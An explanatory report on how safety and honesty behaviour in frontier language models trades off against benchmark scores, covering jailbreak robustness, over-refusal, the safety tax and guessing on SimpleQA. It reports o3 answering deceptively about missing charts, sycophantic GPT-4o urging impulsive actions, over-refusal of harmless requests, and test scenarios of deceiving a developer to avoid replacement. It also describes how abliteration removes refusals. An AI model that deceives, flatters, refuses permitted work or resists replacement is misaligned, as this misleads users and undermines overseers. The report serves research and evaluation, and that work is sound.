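# Robust content behaviour versus benchmark scores in frontier AI development

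## What robust content behaviour is, and how it can conflict with benchmark scores

A large language model is a program that answers questions, writes text and computer code, and increasingly carries out whole tasks for its users. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek), judge a new model in two ways. They score it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. A headline benchmark is one whose score the developer puts forward when it announces the model. Developers also check how the model behaves, such as whether it helps people build weapons, makes things up or flatters users. They mostly report those results in the system card (some call it a model card), the document that describes a model's safety tests at release. Developers want good benchmark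 scores and good behaviour, and often get both, but sometimes a change that improves one makes the other worse and they have to choose between them.

Content behaviour is what a model puts into its answers, as distinct from how hard a problem it can solve. It covers what the model refuses, what it states as fact, how it treats the user, and how it reports its own work.

The other parts of robust content behaviour matter as much as refusal, which gets the most attention. On questions of fact, a model should state only what it knows. If it is unsure, it can abstain, which means answering "I don't know". Confidently stating something false is called hallucinating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model abstained less often than its predecessor on questions it had to answer from memory,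 and so gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

One aspect of how a model treats users is sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with people at the expense of the truth or their own interest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, reports that as well as flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

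When reporting on its own work, a model should say if it couldn't do what the user asked. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a simple test of this. OpenAI removed all the charts from a benchmark of questions about charts and asked the questions anyway. An older model, o3, answered deceptively 87% of the time, and the new gpt-5-thinking did so 9% of the time. Nobody could have learned this from o3's score on the ordinary benchmark, which includes the charts. Unauthorised actions by AI agents, such as breaking into a computer system during a task, are a separate matter, although a developer may weigh them together with honesty when deciding on a release.

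### Robustness

Content robustness is how reliably a model's answers meet the developer's standard when users reword their requests, translate them, spread them over many turns or rewrite them as attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to produce content its developer used training or filters to prevent.

A model can be strict without being robust. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested a range of models on political requests, first worded plainly and then in adversarial paraphrases with the same meaning. It found essentially no relation between how much a model refused at first and how well its refusals survived the rewording. Several Chinese models refused about as much as any in the sample but held up much less well under paraphrase, while Claude and Gemini refused a lot and mostly kept refusing.

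The same weakness affects safety classifiers, the separate, smaller models that check requests and answers and can block them. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested one such classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 3, on many rewordings of a refusal. All of them decline to answer, so all should get about the same safety score, near 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average they did, and "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" averaged 0.976. But on at least one prompt that sentence scored 0.988 lower than the stock refusal, nearly the largest gap possible, and the average doesn't reveal this failure.

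Long conversations can also make models less robust. To test this, Anthropic has a second Claude model play a user who follows a written plan, and counts a conversation as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing the user's purpose, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as a violent extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

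Attackers can try more than once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a multi-turn jailbreak test that accounts for this by counting a model as successful against an attacker with *n* attempts only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n*. A score of 99% would be close to perfect on a mathematics test, but a model that resists 99% of jailbreak attempts has only about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row (0.99 to the power of 100). This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which isn't quite true in practice because a good attacker learns from failure.

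A capability benchmark usually asks each question in one fixed wording, with no one trying to make the model fail, and averages the results. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model can do something, but benchmarks can become less informative over time. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite an analysis of sixty widely used benchmarks in which twenty-nine showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were so close that small differences meant little. They want developers and auditors to report capability and behavioural robustness separately instead of combining them into a single safety score, as composite rankings do.

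### The two errors

A model can err by giving unsafe help in response to a harmful request (harmful compliance) or by declining or diverting a harmless one (over-refusal). *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the rates of these errors as the conditional probabilities P(unsafe answer | harmful request) and P(refusal | harmless request). In one of its examples of over-refusal, a user wrote that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, declined to respond because a reply might seem discriminatory.

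Developers can easily eliminate either error if they ignore the other, since refusing every request prevents compliance with harmful ones and answering every request prevents over-refusal.

In a hypothetical set of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful. Model A refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, so it lets 10 harmful requests through and blocks 99,900 harmless ones. Model B refuses 90% and 1% respectively, so it lets 100 harmful requests through and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. The table adds the two useless extremes and a better model, C, which refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

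| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 9,990 |
| A | 10 | 99,900 |
| C | 10 | 9,990 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 999,000 |

Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that A and B refuse are harmless, about 99 of every 100 for A and 92 of every 100 for B. Switching from A to B means answering 89,910 more harmless requests and 90 more harmful ones, roughly a thousand to one. The switch is probably worthwhile if the harmful requests are for insulting jokes, but probably not if they are for help with a pathogen. Counting total mistakes doesn't settle the choice either, because the model that answers everything makes the fewest in the table, 1,000 compared with B's 10,090.

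A and B could be the same model. Suppose it scores how dangerous each request looks and refuses every request that scores above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff makes it refuse more harmful and harmless requests, and raising the cutoff makes it refuse fewer of both. Plotting one error rate against the other for every possible cutoff gives a trade-off curve. A model can move along this curve without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it has to get better at this to reach C. C is a Pareto improvement on both A and B, meaning that it does better on one error and no worse on the other.

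Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show both kinds of movement. The company tested requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages, first on the bare model and then with the system prompt of its claude.ai service, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic found that the bare model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. The share of unsafe answers fell more than tenfold, with few added refusals. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, were identical in both tests, so this looks like a move along the curve.

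On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 is a Pareto improvement over an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, which scored 98.54% and 0.47% on the same measures. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 scored 96.34% and 0.09%, and Fable 5.1 makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. These results depend partly on what counts as harm. Much of the gap between the models without a system prompt came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 would, for instance, decline to name an injection dose and then explain how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such answers, including some that discouraged drug use.

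The trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance applies to changes along a single model's curve. It may not show up in a comparison across models, because some models have much better curves than others. Hasan and Biswas measured both errors in 21 models with downloadable weights, mostly small and by now old, and found almost no correlation between them (*r* = −0.032). On OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 over-refused only 0.26% of the time but complied with 29.71% of harmful requests. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%, and Qwen-2.5-7B from China did well on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. The harmful-compliance figures are less reliable than the over-refusal figures, since the study's two AI judges disagreed a good deal more about harmful compliance than about refusals.

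Developers can get a better curve by training models to give safe completions instead of making them choose between complying and refusing. A safe completion helps as far as policy allows, for example by explaining a piece of biology in general terms and leaving out the laboratory steps. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 because training on flat refusals had left models brittle when a prompt disguised the user's intent. It reported gains in both safety and helpfulness over o3, which it had trained to refuse.

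OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, explicitly claims a Pareto improvement, meaning that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. The claim is probably true, but the size of the gain is hard to judge because OpenAI built its set of challenging conversations around cases that its existing models had handled poorly. A new model with different weak spots would look better on such a set even if it were no safer overall.

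### Four ways the aims collide

Robust content behaviour and benchmark scores conflict most directly in training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further by rewarding some answers over others, and every reward adjusts the same network. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things it considers, and says that the choice and relative weight of the rewards shape the final behaviour. Rewarding one quality more heavily can therefore change the others. Training a model to behave safely can reduce its general capability, a drop known as the safety tax or alignment tax, which researchers have measured in laboratory experiments.

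Safety training can also make a model less helpful on harmless requests, though how much depends heavily on the method. *TRACE* (2026) compared defences against multi-turn jailbreaks, all on the same small Llama model. Without a defence, the model complied fully with 93.2% of the harmless prompts in one over-refusal test. A training method called STAIR cut that to 44.1%, while the paper's own method left it at 93.0%. The comparison between two other defences, neither of them the paper's own, is perhaps more telling. Each cut the average success rate of attacks from 74.9% to about 44%, but average compliance with harmless prompts was 87.5% under one and 61.1% under the other. A developer that chose the second would lose much more helpfulness for about the same protection.

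A safety classifier placed around a model can also lower its benchmark scores, even though the model itself is unchanged. When the classifier flags a request, the product may block it or fall back to a less capable model. As a precaution, developers often set the classifier to flag some probably harmless requests too. This band of requests is called the safety margin, and Anthropic widened it for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity because the model had become better at hacking. Benchmark questions pass through the same classifier as users' requests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the release, points to a footnote in which Anthropic put the effect at 5.1 points, the difference between Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

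Filters can distort safety tests as well. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of safeguards, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as a request for a plan to repeat a crime and a request for a historical account of it. If a provider's filter blocks the harmful prompt, the model gets a harm score of zero, but if it blocks the harmless one, Scale AI doesn't count that as a refusal. So a model whose filter blocked everything would get perfect scores for both harm and refusals.

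Capability tests sometimes reward behaviour that the developer doesn't want. A quiz that doesn't penalise wrong answers favours a model that guesses over one that abstains. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, favours long ones because they have more chances to cover the points on the grader's list. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. GPT-5.5 beat the newer GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment but trailed it by 56.5 to 57.0 afterwards. A company that reported only raw scores would have had a reason to release GPT-5.5, the wordier model.

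The remaining conflict is over time and money, and it is the hardest to measure. With Astra, OpenAI began to monitor all external use in which the model operates tools, looking for signs that it was acting against instructions. OpenAI calls the computing cost "significant" but gives no figure. Astra was also delayed when OpenAI paused its training earlier in 2026 after a safety incident involving other models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. These measures don't lower benchmark scores, but they make the model later or more expensive, which may matter just as much in a race between a few companies.

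### How a release is decided

OpenAI's 2025 account of the GPT-4o update gives the fullest outline of a release review. The company first tests capabilities such as mathematics and coding, as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Staff who know the intended behaviour well also spend time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The company then runs content-policy tests, which check the model's answers to forbidden or delicate requests. Some of these are launch-blocking, meaning that OpenAI's own rules stop the release if the result is bad. In early 2025 the blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to follow progress than to stop a launch. After the GPT-4o update, it promised to treat both as launch-blocking too.

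The most capable models also undergo red-teaming, in which people or automated attackers try to make the model misbehave. The outside firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. Anthropic reports that the firm found no jailbreak that worked across tasks and no way to get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

Severe harms fall under separate policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tie safeguards to them. Anthropic judged that its 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. OpenAI's framework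 required safeguards for Astra's hacking ability before even OpenAI's own staff could use the model.

Once a model has passed its safety checks, OpenAI tries it on a small share of users and compares reactions to it with reactions to the old version. Governments may also influence a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the release began with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

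The last step is sign-off by the company's executives, which outsiders know least about. OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch" the GPT-4o update despite the misgivings of some expert testers, but didn't name the person or committee who decided. Executives can also approve a model with known problems. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it disclosed that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed this. Businesses that use the model through Anthropic's API don't get that prompt and have to write a similar one themselves if they want its protection.

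## Laboratory experiments on whether safety training lowers test scores

Conflicts inside training are the easiest to study in a laboratory, because a researcher can test a model, train it to refuse harmful requests and test it again. Outsiders can't do this with a frontier model because the developer doesn't release the version from before this training, so nearly all the published measurements come from smaller models with downloadable weights.

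Researchers found a similar trade-off in image classifiers before they looked for one in language models. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues studied adversarial training, in which an image classifier learns from pictures subtly altered to fool it. The training made classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures, and the team proved that for one simple kind of data no classifier can do very well at both. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this trade-off in language models and called it an "alignment tax". Their methods were mild, such as a prompt full of examples of good behaviour, and did not hurt the performance of large models. In 2022, OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make GPT-3 follow instructions in the way people preferred. The resulting model, InstructGPT, got worse at some tests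 of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by continuing to train on some of the original pretraining text during the reinforcement learning.

The safety tax is the score before safety training minus the score after it, on the same tests. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D)

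where θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's weights before and after safety training, D is the set of tests and Φ is the score. A positive result means that the model got worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) builds more into its definition, on which safety training "inevitably" sacrifices general performance. That is better left open, since a few of the experiments below find no loss at all.

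### The experiment behind the name

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The main model was s1.1-32B, which has 32 billion weights and which other researchers had made by training Alibaba's Qwen on worked solutions to hard problems. That training had raised the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

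Huang and colleagues then trained s1.1-32B to imitate 1,000 examples of harmful questions and refusals, going through them five times. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the reasoning is long, differs each time, and covers who might be asking and what harm could follow. They tested the model on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and 1,000 harmful questions not used in training.

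| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |

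Training on SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points and halved the number of harmful answers. Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the reasoning training had added. The model then scored below ordinary Qwen on all three tests, and the number of AIME problems it solved fell from 12 to 4.

Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model also lost accuracy on GPQA, but they did not consistently become safer. DeepSeek's model lost only one point after training on SafeChain data, and its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A model called LIMO lost 8 points after the same training, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A developer who trains on the wrong data can therefore lose accuracy without making the model safer. The SafeChain paper had reported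 that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find this.

The harmfulness figures depend on a broad idea of harm. One question asks what "the f word" is in Spanish. After training on SafeChain, s1.1-32B got the answer wrong, and the automatic judge still marked it as harmful. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal, which matters for a dataset that teaches a single stock response. They used only supervised fine-tuning, meaning imitation of example answers, and they say safety training by reinforcement learning might turn out differently.

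### Where the loss might come from

One explanation is that the safety examples are too unlike the text the model would write itself. Learning to imitate them would change how the model writes in general, including how it works through mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues suspected this because the DeepSeek model, whose scores fell so little after SafeChain, comes from the same family as the larger model that generated the SafeChain reasoning.

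Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. As they increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the model's answers to mathematics problems drifted further from its original answers, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the number at 600 but replaced more and more of the examples with versions in the model's own words, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include the same condition, 600 unaltered examples, but accuracy there was 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second. The individual figures are therefore noisy, but the noise is too small to explain the trend.

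Another explanation is that the gradients for safety training conflict with those for ordinary tasks. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that gives the direction in which small changes would raise the error on some set of examples. Training moves the weights the opposite way. The changes that improve refusals may also raise the error on ordinary tasks, so that each safety update makes the model slightly worse at them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues think this accounts for part of the tax but not all of it.

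Safety training may also shorten the model's reasoning. DirectRefusal trains it to stop thinking after one sentence, and if the habit spreads to mathematics, the model will answer before working through the problem. This fits the larger loss from DirectRefusal. But Xie and colleagues cite other work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off, so length can't be the only cause.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from models refusing problems they can still solve, since a refusal is scored as a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues noticed that models trained on DirectRefusal kept repeating its stock phrases, and they blame this for the low overlap between old and new answers on the mathematics test. After DirectRefusal, the 7-billion-weight model also refused about half of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which only sound dangerous (one asks how to kill a computer process), so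 part of the safety tax may be the same problem as over-refusal.

Just ten DirectRefusal examples raised the model's average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and a thousand raised it to 99.5%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. However, the ten examples produced about as much over-refusal as the thousand, so using fewer examples didn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

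### Remedies during fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the safety data. They give the reasoning from each example to the model they are about to train and ask it to "express this reasoning in your own words", then do the same with the refusal. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or comments on the rewriting task instead of doing it, a filter restores the original. They then fine-tune the model as usual.

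After training on the original DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B's average over four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten data it fell only to 48.7%, a drop of 9.1 points instead of 39.3. For s1.1-32B, on a slightly different set of tests, rewriting reduced the drop from 21.4 points to 8.3. However, it also lowered the larger model's safety score on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, from 91.6% to 82.0%. Another safety dataset, STAR-1, had reduced reasoning scores less to begin with, and rewriting it recovered only 3.4 points.

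In one variant of the experiment, safety training did not lower the reasoning score. Xie and colleagues used QLoRA, a technique that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. After training on the rewritten data, the 7-billion-weight model scored 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its reasoning score before training. Oddly, training on the original data with QLoRA had no effect on safety, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

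*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a method that leaves the data alone and changes the updates instead:

1. Take a small reference set of ordinary examples, 100 to 200 for each ability worth protecting, and compute a gradient for each ability.
2. Compute the safety gradient as usual.
3. Subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along the reference gradients.
4. Update the weights with what remains, and recompute the reference gradients every few steps, because they shift as the model changes.

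In a toy model with two weights, if the reference gradient points along (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (3, 4), the method drops the 3 and uses (0, 4). In general, the corrected gradient is g − U(Uᵀg), where g is the safety gradient and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the reference directions. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the error on ordinary tasks by roughly the inner product of the reference gradient and Δθ. After the subtraction, that product is zero, so the error should barely change. This holds only for small steps and only for abilities the reference set covers.

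The table shows results for two small models after safety training in two stages, in which they first imitated good answers and then learned from pairs of better and worse ones. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and a higher StrongREJECT score means better resistance to harmful requests. The method labelled "Ordinary data mixed in" derives from the InstructGPT remedy.

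| Model | IFEval | MMLU | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before | 64.33 | 73.50 | 44.83 |
| after plain safety training | 51.94 | 72.14 | 95.53 |
| with ordinary data mixed in | 56.93 | 70.86 | 73.16 |
| with projected updates | 63.96 | 70.64 | 97.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before | 67.28 | 71.07 | 56.59 |
| after plain safety training | 43.25 | 69.00 | 99.87 |
| with ordinary data mixed in | 59.15 | 66.71 | 75.73 |
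| with projected updates | 57.67 | 70.00 | 94.48 |

Plain safety training barely changed exam knowledge but badly damaged the ability to follow instructions. Projection recovered almost all of that loss in Qwen and about 60% of it in Llama, while mixing in ordinary data gave up much of the safety. However, projection lengthened a training run (imitation stage only) from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, and Qwen's MMLU score fell further with it than without it. Sun and colleagues also summarise their results as an average gain across safety and capability, but this average can rise while capability falls, so it doesn't measure how much capability was lost. Their "before" models are the public versions, which have already had some safety training, so the table shows the effect of adding more.

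### Rewarding safety and usefulness together

Reinforcement learning gives a developer more control, because it can reward several qualities at once. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for four things when it responds to harmful prompts: assessing the danger explicitly in its reasoning, keeping harmful material out of both reasoning and answer, making the two agree, and offering something useful along with the refusal. GPT-4o scores each one, in most cases against a guideline that another model has written for the prompt. Because these scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement of what is harmful, the paper's term "verifiable" is too strong. It better suits rewards for mathematics or coding, where a program can check the answer or run the code.

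The training mixes these prompts with problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. It also uses a gentler projection, which trims the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. A 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model's average over five capability tests fell from 65.50% to 64.82%, while its average safety score rose from 44.03% to 92.80%. A 14-billion-weight version's capability average rose by half a point. The group also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and is by far the largest model in these experiments. Its MMLU score fell from 86.63% to 85.29%.

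*SAVeR²* presents this as effectively eliminating the loss of capability from safety training, which overstates the result. That training included mathematics and code practice, which could hide a loss. The 7-billion-weight model still dropped 6 points on one coding test, LiveCodeBench. Most of the harm had shifted from capability scores to over-refusal. The model's false refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.67% to 22.33% even with extra training to prevent them, and to 47.67% without it.

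Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, aims to reduce over-refusal by changing the reward. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI describe it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). One grader scores how helpful an answer is, another scores how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. In an example with invented scores, a user asks about a poison. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of how the poison affects the body and how doctors treat it, without the recipe, might score 0.6 and 1, for the highest reward of 0.6. If the two scores were added instead, the full instructions would get 1, close to the curt refusal's 1.1, and a small extra weight on helpfulness would put them ahead of the refusal.

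Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in a controlled experiment, so the difference in results came from the safety method rather than a newer or larger model. The safe-completion model was safer, especially on dual-use questions, where the same information could help a student or an attacker. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was more helpful. This is probably the best evidence from a frontier company that a better method can make a model both safer and more helpful. However, the experiment compared two safety methods and didn't test how much either lowers performance relative to no safety training.

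*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar design in a different way. A grader answers up to 167 specific questions about each response, and the answers are converted into scores between −1 and 1 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The basic reward is the average of the three or the harmlessness score, whichever is lower. A response that scores 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness averages 0.5 but gets a reward of −0.5, so high scores on the other two measures can't make up for a harmful answer. Dineen and colleagues report that an 8-billion-weight Llama became much safer and kept or improved its accuracy on three reasoning tests, even though all the training prompts were harmful. The grader was an "uncensored" Llama, because models with thorough safety training often refuse to read the material they are supposed to grade.

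### Starting earlier, in pretraining

All these methods change a model that has already learned most of what it knows. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) instead trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and varied their training text. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic stories, news articles and research papers in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. The study then tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with a good option and a tempting bad one, such as deceiving the developer to avoid replacement.

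On scenarios that matched the synthetic documents, the model trained without them chose the bad option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On scenarios with no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. The gap remained after later training in ordinary helpfulness and safety. The average score on seven capability tests was 4 points lower with the documents, falling from 49% to 45%, or about 2 points lower if they were added only near the end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues consider this minimal, but a company that advertises gains of a point or two might not. With one run of each model, chance could account for some of the difference. The scenarios test choices about deception and power, not whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the results are only indirect evidence about content robustness.

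### Whether other languages pay more

Nearly all of these capability scores come from tests in English. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared how much helpfulness models lose to safety training in different languages. They gave four large open models harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then compared each answer with one from an "unaligned" copy of the same model. They measured the loss in each language by how often GPT-5-mini rated the unaligned copy's answer more helpful.

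This loss was on average 19.3 points larger outside English than in English for Gemma 3, and 10.9 points larger for Qwen2.5. For Llama 3.3 the difference was 0.6 points, and for Qwen3 the loss was 10.3 points smaller outside English. The paper's main claim, that users of other languages consistently lose more, therefore clearly holds for only two of the four families. In those two, the gap mostly disappeared on ordinary requests, which links it to sensitive topics. Refusals explain only part of the gap. Often both versions answered, but the safety-trained one gave less detail and fewer practical steps.

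The weak point of this comparison is the unaligned copy. Developers don't release their models as they were before safety training, so Yoon and colleagues used "abliterated" ones. Abliteration means finding the direction in a model's internal activity that goes with refusals, then removing it from the weights. This takes out the refusals but not everything else that safety training changed, and it may also damage the model. In English, the judge preferred Gemma's abliterated copy only about 17% of the time. Taken literally, this result means safety training made Gemma much more helpful on these prompts in all six languages, though by less outside English. It seems at least as likely that abliteration made the copy worse.

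The removal also worked better on some models than others. On English jailbreak prompts, Gemma's copy gave unsafe answers 84% of the time and Llama's only 30%, so Llama's tiny gap may just mean that its copy was still fairly well aligned. Yoon and colleagues ran one check without abliteration, training two versions of a small Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples were safety data. English scores again fell the most. That matches their main result for Qwen3, but Qwen3 is the exception to the overall pattern of larger drops in other languages. Nobody has yet confirmed that pattern without relying on abliterated copies.

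### From small models to the frontier

OpenAI reports a Pareto improvement on both errors for GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable model it had broadly released. Of the frontier results, this one looks most as if it avoids the trade-off, but the company's safety overview gives no figures for either error. Some of the methods resemble the laboratory remedies, since OpenAI made alignment changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. That could reduce both errors across all users, because OpenAI no longer has to set one level of caution for everyone.

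None of this rules out that safety training lowered Astra's test scores. A new model can beat the old one on every test and still score lower than it would have without safety training. Measuring the effect would require a score from Astra before that training, which the overview doesn't include. Comparisons between released models, such as those in public rankings, can't replace that score because the models differ in many other ways.

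The size of the laboratory losses probably doesn't carry over to frontier models. The experiments trained finished models on a thousand refusals and nothing else, five times through, a crude method that no frontier developer is likely to use. The losses also varied widely between similar experiments. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, s1.1-32B's score on MATH500 fell from 91.6% to 48.8% after training on DirectRefusal. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, with the same model and dataset and much the same training settings, it fell from 92.6% to 74.4%. There is no simple trend with model size either. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the larger model lost far less than the smaller one on MATH500 (18 points against 71) but more on GPQA (25 against 14).

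The underlying problem very likely carries over to frontier models, because there too every reward adjusts the same weights. With careful methods, the loss on headline benchmarks may be only a point or two, though that guess relies heavily on one MMLU score from one 671-billion-weight model. The remaining drawbacks would then be refusals of harmless questions, thinner answers on sensitive topics and longer training runs, which headline benchmarks don't measure. Filters outside the model cause a separate loss, and for that, at least, Anthropic has published a measurement.

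## SimpleQA: a factual test on which guessing raises the score

Teaching a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure can lower its score on a factual quiz without reducing what it knows. Unlike the safety tax, which comes from changes to the model's weights, this loss comes from the marking scheme, because most quizzes give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A second model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's stated ideal, in *Introducing SimpleQA*, is a model that gets as many questions right as possible and as few wrong as possible. Those are separate goals, but people who compare models often quote only accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. OpenAI's *Why language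 models hallucinate* (2025) gives the full results for two of the company's small models:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

On accuracy, o4-mini scored two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got about 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%.

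### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that results like these are a predictable effect of the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* points from answering and 0 from abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a model that guesses strangers' birthdays will earn about 1 point per 365 guesses.

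This affects the models because developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which version to release. A change that makes a model abstain more will look as if it made the model worse. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, SWE-bench (which asks models to fix real software bugs) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions). The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader whose instructions may lead it to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. The researchers therefore doubt that another specialised hallucination test would change much while the main tests all reward guessing.

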